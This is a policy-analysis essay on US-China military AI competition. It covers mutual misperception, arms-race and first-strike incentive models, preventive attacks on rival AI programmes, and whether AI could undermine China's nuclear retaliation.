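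Some authors expected AI to help commanders look up similar wars in history at first, then to write operational plans, and finally to dominate decisions on the battlefield. They thought this last stage was likely partly because a language model had outscored more than 90 percent of candidates on the American bar exam, which suggested to them that it might also surpass most commanders.

This inference is weak. A bar exam has settled questions and answers, whereas commanders have to act on reports that may be false because the enemy is trying to deceive them. Another argument in the sample has a similar gap. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned to play Go without studying human games, and some authors concluded that AI could likewise learn to predict wars without studying human experience. But AlphaZero could play millions of games because the rules of Go are simple and fixed. Nobody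 has a simulator that reproduces a war over Taiwan that accurately, and a system trained on a poor simulation would learn strategies that might fail in the real war.

Other articles in the same newspaper raised many of these objections, warning that battlefield data is unlabelled and full of deception, that biased training could cause malfunctions, and that uncrewed weapons might start a fight nobody intended. Takagi therefore argued that the PLA knows the limits of current AI and is betting that future AI will create a new form of war, whose rules the PLA can write before its rivals do.

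Takagi offered a historical case on each side of this bet. In the 1920s, theorists led by the Italian Giulio Douhet argued that bombers alone could win wars by terrorizing civilians. The Second World War proved them wrong, and defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. German officers in the 1920s built a theory around the tank, also a young technology, and in 1940 they defeated a French army that had more and better tanks. PLA Daily's optimists could turn out to resemble either group. Takagi's evidence doesn't show which, because the articles only make proposals and arguments, and the PLA could print them all without adopting any of the ideas.

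Scepticism about AI can also be a misreading. Several authors in the sample of 59 articles called AI "weak", meaning suited only to narrow tasks with clear boundaries, and some thought it could not reason beyond mathematical calculation. The sample ends in December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT. General-purpose models have since become capable of long and varied tasks, so these authors underestimated AI's progress. Their complaints about combat data and underwater sensors have held up better, since a more capable model doesn't supply either.

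### Does each side think it is behind?

Bresnick described Chinese worries as an "inverse anxiety" to American ones, with experts in each country fearing that the other has pulled ahead. If both are talking about the same capability at the same time, at least one of them must be wrong. However, the evidence for mutual misreading is uneven.

Three searches of the Chinese literature, by CSET, Bresnick and Zeng, found that authors saw the United States as ahead. The searches drew partly on the same kinds of journals, so they are not fully independent. Dahm found the same view among the PLA writers he cited, most of whom wrote in official media. The evidence for what Americans believe comes largely from interviews and speeches, which reporters may select because they are alarming. A fair comparison would take 59 articles from American military journals and count how many of their authors thought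 China was ahead.

The most recent evidence suggests that Chinese pessimism has lasted, whereas Americans disagree among themselves or feel behind only in particular areas. Analysts told Military Times in April 2026 that China was choosing its AI projects carefully and did not expect to match the United States soon, which fits what Wang, Lathrop and colleagues found among PLA decision-makers. American opinion in 2026 seems to have been divided, with Hegseth confident and other officials alarmed by the parade.

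Both sides could also be right, because each may lead in different areas. Probasco and colleagues describe China as a leader in facial recognition and competitive with the United States in language models. However, its large defence companies have struggled to develop the technologies that intelligentization needs, and the PLA increasingly looks to commercial suppliers for them. The United States has better access to advanced chips and much more recent experience of war. An American officer worried about the supply of cheap drones and a Chinese officer worried about combat data may both be judging the balance correctly.

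People in both countries may exaggerate the other side's lead to win funding. An engineer in Xi'an and an executive in California can each ask for more money by saying that the other country is ahead. Such claims do not show that the speakers misread the other side, because they may not believe what they are saying, but they can still mislead the officials who hear them. The US Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles gave senators a reason to attack President Eisenhower's defence policy, and those senators did not need to share the Air Force's interest in the budget to be persuaded by its numbers.

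The evidence only partly supports the claim that each side thinks it is behind. Chinese experts have consistently believed that the PLA trails the American military in AI. They were probably right, though some overestimated the gap. Some prominent Americans have overestimated China's progress, but the Pentagon has underestimated China in at least one related field.

### How overestimates feed a build-up

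Richardson's model can show how much such errors might matter. In the earlier example, each country had a reaction of 0.5, and both settled at a level of 2. Now suppose that each overestimates the other's arms by half. Its reaction to the other's real arms rises to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and both settle at a level of 4. At that level, each believes the other has 6, which adds 0.5 × 6 = 3 to the rate of building. The constant adds 1 and fatigue subtracts 4, so the build-up stops.

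| Each side's estimate of the other's arms | Effective reaction | Level at which each settles |
|---|---|---|
| Half the real level | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| Accurate | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 times the real level | 0.75 | 4 |
| Twice the real level | 1 | None; both keep building |

An error of 50 percent thus doubles the arms on both sides, because each country builds more in response to its mistaken estimate, and the other then responds to that real increase. The buildup can also hide the mistake. When both countries were at 2, each would have estimated the other's level at 3. Once both have reacted, the real level is 4, and an official who looks up the old estimate could conclude that it was too low.

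One country's error is enough to raise both levels. If only A overestimates B's arms by half, A settles at 2.8 and B at 2.4. B judges A's arms correctly but still ends up with more than it would have if A had judged B's correctly.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast of what China or the United States will build. If a large threat discourages a response, as Wohlstetter thought it could, an overestimate would lead a country to build less. The model also assumes the error never goes away. American satellites showed that the missile gap didn't exist about four years after the fear of it began, although by then the new missile programmes were well under way. Neither country has a comparable way to inspect the other's military software, so an overestimate of AI could last long enough for both to build in response.

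## How fear of attack creates an incentive to strike first

Fear of a rival can lead a government to attack first as well as to build weapons. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) explained how this can happen even when neither side wants a war. He described a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is having the same thought.

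Schelling asked whether such fears would multiply, so that a small risk of attack became a large one as each side worried about the other's worry. In one example, each player gets 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack at once and −0.5 if the other catches it by surprise. Each player also has a chance, known to both, of attacking when it shouldn't, through error or irrationality. If that chance is 20 percent for each, waiting is worth 0.64 to each player and attacking only 0.4, so both wait. If one player's chance rises above 50 percent, the other does better by attacking. The first player can foresee this, so it attacks as well.

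Among players who calculate, then, fear changes nothing below a threshold and leads both sides to attack above it. Schelling got a gradual spiral only when he assumed the players were nervous rather than calculating, so that each became more likely to shoot as the other looked more frightened. That version is a pair of equations much like Richardson's, with fear in place of arms.

### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

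A government makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike. An example would be Chinese commanders firing first because they believed American bombers were on their way. A government makes a preventive attack because it expects the balance of power to shift against it, even if the enemy has no plan to attack now. Beijing would be acting preventively if it sabotaged an American data centre because it feared what the AI trained there could do in five years.

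The same missile strike could also be neither. If Beijing had already decided to conquer Taiwan and struck an American base to clear the way, fear of an American attack might affect the timing, but it wouldn't be the reason for the war.

Writers on AI often use these words differently. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses "preemptive" for an attack on an unfinished AI project, which is preventive by the definitions here. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses "preemption" for deploying a powerful AI system before a rival does, which involves no attack.

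### A threshold for striking first

Suppose that peace costs a government 0, striking first costs it F, and being struck first costs it S, which is larger than F. The government thinks that the other side will attack with probability p. If it waits, it pays S when the attack comes and nothing when it doesn't, so waiting costs p × S on average. Striking costs F for certain. The government therefore prefers to strike when p × S is greater than F, or

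p > F / S

Suppose a state expects to lose F if it strikes first, S if its rival strikes first, and nothing if neither attacks. With F at 60 and S at 100, it strikes only if it thinks the chance that its rival will attack is above 60 percent. If F falls to 40 and S rises to 120, the threshold drops to 33 percent.

| Situation | Cost of striking first (F) | Cost of being struck first (S) | Threshold |
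|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| First strike becomes more effective | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Late response becomes costlier | 60 | 120 | 50% |
| Both | 40 | 120 | 33% |

A change on one side can be enough to make both attack. Suppose governments A and B each think there is a 40 percent chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own. If each prefers to strike first only when that chance exceeds 60 percent, both wait. If A's threshold then falls to 33 percent, A prefers to strike. B can work this out, so it expects an attack and wants to fire first, even though B's own forces have not changed.

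The model allows only two choices, while a real government can also put forces on alert, negotiate or back down. It assumes that the government knows exactly how bad each outcome would be, which no government does. It also assumes that the outcome of striking first is equally bad whether or not the enemy was about to attack, but in Schelling's example, surprise is less of an advantage if both sides attack at once.

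The most important assumption may be that peace involves no loss. A government that expects to lose a crisis without a fight may count peace as a loss too. If that loss is 20, the threshold falls from 60 to 50 percent in the first row and from 33 to 20 percent in the last. The percentages are only illustrations, but each change would go in the same direction with other reasonable numbers.

### Satellites, data links and command networks in a Taiwan crisis

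Suppose China has blockaded Taiwan and the United States has sent ships and aircraft, but nobody has fired. American forces would depend on satellites, data links and command networks, and Chinese missile units would need similar systems to hit a ship moving hundreds of miles offshore. Each side would have reason to attack the other's network and to fear an attack on its own.

AI could make a first strike on such a network more effective by helping the attacker find its weak points, as PLA doctrine intends. If China could disable the right satellites and relay stations in the first hour, American ships would find fewer targets and Chinese losses would fall, lowering F. An American strike on China's satellites and radars could reduce American losses in the same way. There is no public evidence that either military can do this reliably.

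Cyberattacks add a reason to strike early. An intruder with access to a satellite's ground station may lose that access when the defenders change passwords or repair software, and defenders are most likely to check their systems in a crisis. A commander who plans to use the access might fear losing it by waiting even a day.

Forces could also lose more by responding late as they come to depend on AI. Officers who use software to sort thousands of sensor reports get less practice doing it by hand. If an attack then cuts the data links, the software keeps working from old reports, and the officers may not immediately notice that the enemy's ships have moved. A force that had never used the software would lose less when the links went down. This dependence raises S, even if the software makes the force much better as long as its network survives.

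AI can also make each side think the other is more likely to attack. An intruder looking for secrets in a ground station may leave the same traces as one preparing to shut it down, and the defenders may overestimate what the intruder's software could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. This follows from the model because p is what a government believes about its enemy, accurate or not.

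The three effects can combine. Suppose both governments enter the crisis with F at 60 and S at 100, and each sees a 30 percent chance that the other will attack. AI then lowers F to 40 and raises S to 120, which brings the threshold for striking first down to 33 percent, so both still wait. Then each finds an intruder in its satellite control system and raises its estimate to 35 percent. Both now prefer to strike, although both intruders may only have been spying.

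Leaders may find it easier to strike first in space than at sea. Jamming a satellite kills nobody, so a government might regard it as a limited move. But the other side could see the loss of its satellites as the start of a much larger attack, especially if those satellites also serve its nuclear forces.

### Dispersed forces and better warning

AI can also weaken the incentive to strike first. If a military spreads its communications over 500 small satellites instead of five large ones, an attacker can't cut them off with a few shots. Software can reroute messages around broken links, and drones with enough autonomy can continue a mission after losing contact with headquarters. These measures reduce both what a first strike achieves and the damage from being struck first. If F rises to 70 and S falls to 80, the threshold rises to about 88 percent.

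Better warning helps in a similar way. An air force that expects an hour's warning of an attack can move its aircraft in time, so it has less need to strike first to avoid losing them on the ground. Good sensors might also show that an alarming deployment is only an exercise.

Schelling argued that if a country fears its enemy will attack out of fear, it may gain by making itself visibly less capable of a surprise attack, or even by paying to improve the enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. By this logic, an American ability to blind all of China's satellites at once would be useful in a war but could also make war more likely.

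Dispersal works best if a military does it before a crisis, because aircraft that scatter to remote airfields during one may look as if they are preparing to attack. Warning sensors can also raise p by accurately detecting that the enemy has put its forces on alert, even if the enemy did so out of fear. Some targets are also hard to disperse. A military can field many cheap satellites and drones, but aircraft carriers, large air bases and major headquarters will remain few and valuable for years.

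Outsiders can't tell whether dispersal currently outweighs the dangers, because both militaries keep their networks' weaknesses secret. The case for dispersal does show that AI has no fixed effect on the threshold. The effect depends largely on whether each military uses AI mainly to attack networks or to keep its own working after an attack.

### How often leaders have pre-empted

Truly pre-emptive wars are rare. In a 1995 article, the political scientist Dan Reiter reviewed the interstate wars since 1816 and found only three pre-emptive ones: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

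Leaders have held back even when they were nearly sure an attack was coming. In October 1973, Israel's government learned that Egypt and Syria would attack within hours. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused to strike first, partly because she feared losing American support. When p is close to 1, striking first is the better choice in the model unless F is at least as large as S. The political damage from appearing to start a war can make F that large, and Washington and Beijing would both have allies or trading partners to consider in a Taiwan crisis.

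This record is only partly reassuring. One of the three cases was among the most destructive wars in history, and another brought Chinese and American troops into combat with each other. None began as a confrontation between two nuclear powers whose forces depended on satellites and computer networks.

Preventive motives have probably been much more common than pre-emptive ones. Of 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars, between 19 and 33 percent were pre-emptive or preventive, depending on how scholars classify them. If Reiter is right that few wars were pre-emptive, most of these were preventive.

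### The argument for attacking a rival's AI programme

In AI, the usual argument for preventive attack concerns systems much more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most mental tasks at least as well as people, and superintelligence would far surpass them. Katzke and Futerman explain why a state might attack a rival that was close to building superintelligence:

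1. The first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, including the ability to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
2. Its rivals know this, and they care about their survival above all.
3. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories could stop the project without provoking full nuclear retaliation.
4. The attack has to come before the project is finished, because afterwards the rivals would be too weak to resist.

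Katzke and Futerman take the first two premises from Americans who want the United States to race for superintelligence, and don't try to prove them. They argue that anyone who accepts these premises as a reason to race must also accept that racing invites attack. They consider three reasons rivals might not attack. The rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States would have little reason to race them. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the electricity, chips and researchers it would need. Or the rivals might expect to win, which would require a dangerously close race.

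The leading state could promise not to abuse its advantage, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why its rivals might not believe the promise. An aggressive government could behave well until it had the advantage and then break its word. A sincere government could change its mind or lose power to a more aggressive successor.

A state has an incentive to strike first if its expected loss from attacking is smaller than its expected loss from waiting. Let q be the chance that the rival gains decisive superiority and uses it, L the loss if it does, s the chance that an attack prevents this, and K the loss from the attack itself, including retaliation. The expected loss from waiting is q × L. The expected loss from attacking is K + (1 − s) × q × L, because the original danger remains if the attack fails. Attacking is therefore preferable when s × q × L is greater than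 K. In the table, L is 100.

| Case | q | s | K | s × q × L | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The argument's premises hold | 50% | 80% | 30 | 40 | Yes |
| Superiority is doubtful | 20% | 80% | 30 | 16 | No |
| The programme is hard to destroy | 50% | 50% | 30 | 25 | No |
| Retaliation would be severe | 50% | 80% | 60 | 40 | No |

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash (2025), uses similar variables. Clark (2025) quotes them in *Import AI 430* as the expected shift in power, the effectiveness and costs of different preventive strategies, and whether leaders regard conflict with the rival as inevitable. Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This makes the leader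 the more likely attacker, so Beijing may have more to fear from a successful American programme than an American strategist would suppose.

### What the formal models add

Most formal models of the AI race are about whether states would keep racing, not whether they would attack. They are still relevant to the risk of a first strike, because a government has less reason to attack a rival that might stop voluntarily.

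Katzke and Futerman model the race as a trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. This result depends heavily on the low payoff for racing alone, which reflects their view that the winner could provoke a war, lose control of its own AI or damage its own democracy. If racing alone were worth 12, each state would do better by racing, whatever the other did.

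Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion with a model of a race that is already under way, in which even a large risk of catastrophe does not make the two sides slow down. Suppose that deploying first is worth 50, coming second is worth 0, and there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000, whoever deploys. The expected loss from catastrophe is 100 either way, so a state that deploys first gets 50 − 100 = −50, while one that waits gets −100. Deploying is better by 50 however large the catastrophe is, because the expected loss from it is the same for both choices. Tan calls the conditions in which states deploy despite expecting a net loss the "suicide region".

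This argument holds only if waiting doesn't make the catastrophe less likely. If a rival under less pressure would take more care and cut the risk to 4 percent, waiting would mean a loss of 40 and be better than deploying. Tan also assumes that the second state gets almost nothing. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who looked at the choice before a race begins. They found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

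Together, the models show that states could rationally keep racing under some assumptions and hold back under others, but not which assumptions fit the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which states that were losing the race regularly went to war, though players in a game don't face the consequences of a real war.

### Would a government really do it?

Decisive superiority may be far off or impossible, and governments may not believe in it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they lack concrete evidence of it. Even leaders who take it seriously could doubt that it would be decisive, that the rival was about to get it, or that the rival would use it to destroy them. If a government gave the first of these a 50 percent chance of being true, and each of the others a 50 percent chance if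 the earlier ones were true, then q, the chance that all three are true, would be only 12.5 percent. Slow adoption would reduce the danger further, because a state that expects to have time to catch up has less reason to attack.

China may also see stealing American AI research as a better option than attacking it. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing might let American companies go first, steal what it can from them, and try to put the technology to better use. An attack would then destroy the research that China hoped to copy. This strategy would fit the PLA's record of studying and imitating American programmes, although that record doesn't show what Beijing would do if it thought its survival was at stake.

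Doubt is a fragile protection, however. According to Rendall and colleagues, the expected time until AGI arrives has shortened quickly, and many experts now expect it within a decade. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. If leaders saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, q could rise within months, with little time left to find another solution.

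A second objection is that AI programmes are hard to destroy. A missile can wreck a data centre, but it can't erase copies of a model stored elsewhere or what the researchers know. States can also spread their computing over many sites, harden them and keep spare capacity, as Burdette and Demelash recommend. But protection is expensive, and Mueller notes that an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. Secrecy may also make a project more vulnerable, since gathering its chips and staff in one guarded place to stop leaks makes them easier to attack.

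Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would make this vulnerability the basis of deterrence, in a proposal they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". Any state that tried to build superintelligence alone would expect its rivals to disable the project, first by covert sabotage and, if necessary, by open cyberattacks or missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think this would slow progress but not stop it permanently. They also warn that if projects became resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and that a state might bomb a data centre it wrongly believed was training the most advanced AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

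The strongest objection is that both states have nuclear weapons. The risk of nuclear retaliation raises K, since an attack on American or Chinese soil could escalate beyond anyone's control. Nuclear weapons also lower L if they would still protect the state that lost the AI race. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that they would, because even a state with much better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival whose forces were properly arranged. If he is right, losing the race would be bad but survivable, and attacking to avoid it would make little sense.

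Rendall and colleagues note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But American aircraft could photograph the Soviet missiles in Cuba. A data centre may be training a weapon, a customer-service program or both, and a leader would struggle to justify risking nuclear war on such ambiguous evidence.

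Nuclear deterrence is weaker against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Sabotage can also risk so little that it is worth trying even if it will probably fail. With q at 50 percent and L at 100, an operation that causes the attacker a loss of 5 is worth attempting if it has more than a 10 percent chance of success. Sabotage is therefore a more plausible form of preventive attack than a missile strike. But the attacker could lose much more during a Taiwan crisis, when the victim might take the failure of its computers as the first move of a war.

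## Could AI threaten China's nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear weapons deter a first strike only if some of them would survive it. AI could improve American sensors, missiles and interceptors. Because China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, it has more reason to worry that these improvements could together take away its ability to retaliate.

### The two arsenals

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that in January 2026 the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and China had about 620. The gap in weapons ready for use is proportionally wider. The United States had about 1,770 warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces, while China had perhaps 34 and kept the rest in storage. Chinese troops would have to move the stored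 warheads to launchers in a crisis.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) assigns 601 of China's warheads to the forces below and the other 19 to missiles still entering service.

| Chinese force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| New silos for intercontinental missiles | 320 | 150 |
| Older silo-based missiles (DF-5) | 23 | 71 |
| Intercontinental missiles on trucks | 132 | 188 |
| Missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72 |
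| DF-26 medium-distance missiles on trucks | 300 | 100 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |

If an attack destroyed 95 percent of each country's warheads, the United States would have 185 left and China 31. The United States keeps about 970 warheads on submarines, which are the hardest launchers to find. China's position used to be much weaker. In 2019 it had about 290 warheads, mostly on missiles that could not reach the continental United States (Zhang 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*).

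SIPRI's estimate of China's arsenal rose by only 20 warheads during 2025. According to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026), China would have to build several times faster to reach the Pentagon's projection for 2030. Before the Pentagon's recent underestimates, American forecasts were far too high. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it would have over 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's figure for 2020 was in the low 200s.

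### What a disarming strike must do

A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it can use them. The attacker has to find each weapon, identify it, track it, hit it and confirm that it was destroyed. Missile defences then have to intercept any surviving missiles that the country launches.

China's new silo fields are easy to find in commercial satellite images. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, China also keeps its mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attack could catch many of them parked. They become much harder to find once China expects an attack and sends them onto roads and into tunnels. AI can search far more images than people could, though it cannot find a launcher that no satellite has photographed. It can also combine faint readings from many sensors to estimate a submarine's likely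 position. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* lists both among AI's plausible uses.

The attacker then has to identify which silos hold missiles. The Pentagon estimated in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 of its 320 new silos. A closed silo looks much the same whether it is full or empty. Software might find clues in years of images, such as which silos maintenance convoys visit, but a cautious attacker would still aim at all 320. At two warheads per silo, that would take 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed.

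The main difficulty in targeting mobile launchers is tracking them. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres during a missile's 30-minute flight. The attacker therefore needs very frequent sightings, or weapons much closer to the target. AI can predict which roads a driver is likely to take, but it can't detect launchers inside a mountain. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues think even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some of the missiles it can hide in tunnels.

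Submarines may be the weakest part of China's force. China has only six missile submarines, each with 12 missiles, and they tend to be easier to detect than American ones. Any in port when an attack begins are as easy to find as a silo. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes the argument that networks of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft could make missile submarines much easier to threaten.

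The strikes must land at nearly the same time, because the first explosions would alert the remaining crews, who could then scatter or fire. AI can help plan such an attack and steer weapons in their last seconds of flight, but it can't make up for a shortage of missiles or a motor that fails to ignite. Software can compare images from before and after the strike to confirm the results, but dust may hide the target, and a surviving crew may launch before another satellite passes over.

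Current American defences could intercept only a small retaliation. Pimpale counts 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. If the United States fires four at each incoming warhead, it can engage 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is about 63 percent if each shot is independent. Decoys would lower the odds by drawing interceptors away. AI might help to tell decoys from warheads, but it would not increase the number of interceptors.

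Golden Dome, the missile-defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would add more interceptors, including some in orbit. A system that could stop 30 warheads would do little against China's whole arsenal, but it could stop nearly all the warheads left after an attack that destroyed 95 percent of them. Chinese planners may therefore see Golden Dome as part of a plan to strike first, even if Washington builds it only for defence.

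### How many launchers would survive

If China has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, ten survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.003 percent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
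| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 90 to 99 percent makes complete success more than 10,000 times as likely, but even at 99 percent the attacker has a 63 percent chance of facing at least one surviving launcher.

Each percentage in the first column is the combined result of finding, identifying, tracking and hitting the launchers. To destroy 90 percent of them, the attacker needs each step to work about 97.4 percent of the time, and to destroy 99 percent, about 99.75 percent of the time. A small improvement in image recognition won't get the attacker to 99 percent if the missiles fail 3 percent of the time.

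Confirming which launchers a strike missed can help the attacker, because it can fire at them again. If each attempt has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, two attempts destroy 99 percent of the targeted launchers on average. But this works only for ordinary misses. The attacker can't fire again at a launcher it never found, and a second shot is useless if the launcher has already fired its missile.

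The calculation also assumes that the launchers survive or fail independently, which may be badly wrong. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the attacker cuts Chinese commanders off from all their launchers at once, so that surviving crews never receive an order. The average number of launchers able to retaliate would fall only from ten to eight, but the chance that none can retaliate would rise from 0.003 percent to 20 percent.

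China has a particular reason to worry about this because its launch orders have to come from the Central Military Commission and most of its warheads are in storage. The Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, a summary of a talk by the Chinese nuclear strategist Wu Riqiang, describes China as putting political control ahead of survivability. Beijing could allow local commanders to fire if they lost contact with headquarters, but then an accidental communications failure, such as a broken cable, might start a nuclear war.

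Camouflage can fail in the same way, because software that learns to recognize the netting over one launcher may recognize it over all of them. But linked failures can also ruin the attack. A trick that fools the software once could hide dozens of launchers, and the attacker might not discover this until those launchers fired.

### Wu's estimates

By Western standards, China's odds of being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack have been poor for decades. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that this ability had been, and remained, "far from assured".

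Wu concluded that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu calls the underlying idea "first strike uncertainty". China can deter an attack without being sure that it could retaliate, as long as the attacker can't be confident of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons. That uncertainty has to be high enough, but a 63 percent chance of facing a surviving missile would presumably make an attacker hesitate, since one missile could destroy a city.

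These findings can support opposite conclusions about AI. If China was content with such poor odds, a modest improvement in American targeting might not alarm it. But even a modest improvement could threaten a force that might barely survive a first strike. Wu leaned towards the first conclusion. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory where he also presented this work, reported that he thought the United States was highly unlikely to be able to push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's wealth and technical ability (LLNL, 2019). His estimates predate both China's new silos, which add hundreds of targets, and the recent advances in AI.

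### Can countermeasures defeat very advanced AI?

James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that even AI far beyond today's could not make a disarming strike reliable. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse them against the real enemy. An attacker could use AI to simulate the strike many times, but would have no data from real attacks to check whether the simulation was accurate.

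The defender can also make the problem harder by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, and choosing movements at random. If a commander decides whether to move a launcher by flipping a coin in private, AI cannot predict the decision before the order goes out. Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be impossible for any computer because too much of the necessary information is missing.

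If missiles became unreliable, a state could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia has developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence. Fearon also mentions smuggling small bombs into the enemy's country, and cites Andrew Lim's suggestion that China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could hunt them. Some of these measures would be alarming in peacetime.

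The argument's weakest point is timing, because countermeasures take years to build. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about 90% by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then build what it needs for a disarming strike faster than its rival could respond. Pimpale imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

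Threatening China's nuclear retaliation would require a large and lasting lead. American experts estimate that China is only months behind in leading AI models, and cheaper manufacturing would also lower the cost of decoys. Even a country with 100,000 interceptors would never have tested them against a real Chinese attack. Fearon's case therefore seems strong as long as China can keep adapting. It is less reassuring if American capabilities improve suddenly and China needs a few years to finish its countermeasures.

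Fearon thinks a planned disarming strike is unlikely, but he doesn't claim that those years would be safe. He thinks fear of a strike could be dangerous in an intense crisis, and that the weapons that states build to restore their confidence could bring new risks.

### Why is China building more?

Zhang argues that China has always sized its nuclear force against its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could strike back at Soviet cities. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and American missile defences and weapons for attacking nuclear forces made China's small arsenal look vulnerable. Beijing decided how large the new force would be during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

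If those dates are right, neither Golden Dome nor today's AI can have started the build-up. Beijing was deciding how many weapons it wanted soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. American AI could still affect how far the build-up goes, and Zhang expects the final size of the arsenal to depend heavily on which defences and strike weapons the United States builds.

The new silos are consistent with China wanting a force that can survive an attack. According to Kristensen and Korda, missiles with several independently aimed warheads are useful for destroying an enemy's silos quickly. China has had this technology since the early 1980s but does not seem to have used it in the new silo fields. Many missiles with one warhead each better suit a country that wants to force an attacker to hit more targets.

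The need to be able to retaliate explains other Chinese weapons less well. The Pentagon believes China is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, and that the highly accurate DF-26 missile would be well suited to carry them. Such weapons would be more useful in a limited nuclear war in Asia than for retaliating against American cities.

Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that American capabilities might push China to expand its nuclear force or adopt a posture such as launch on warning. China has since expanded its force and appears to be moving towards launch on warning. Because the warning came first, it is stronger evidence that American capabilities drove these changes than an explanation devised afterwards would be. It isn't decisive, since China would also have expanded its force if it had wanted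 more nuclear weapons for prestige or coercion.

Tong Zhao, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2021), gives politics a larger role. Chinese experts had worried for decades about American missile defence and precise conventional weapons, and they agreed that China should modernize gradually. China's leaders did not order a massive build-up because they had other priorities and saw no immediate external threat. In Zhao's account, their calculations changed as disputes with Western countries grew. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2024) study, China's stated aim of building a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system" also makes it unclear whether Beijing still wants only nuclear stability with Washington.

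Zhang's and Zhao's explanations differ less than they appear to, because deciding which country is the main adversary is itself a political judgement. China had long feared for its arsenal's survival without building hundreds of silos, so that fear alone can't explain why it built them when it did. Most plausibly, American capabilities gave China a reason to want a larger force, and worsening relations persuaded its leaders to pay for one.

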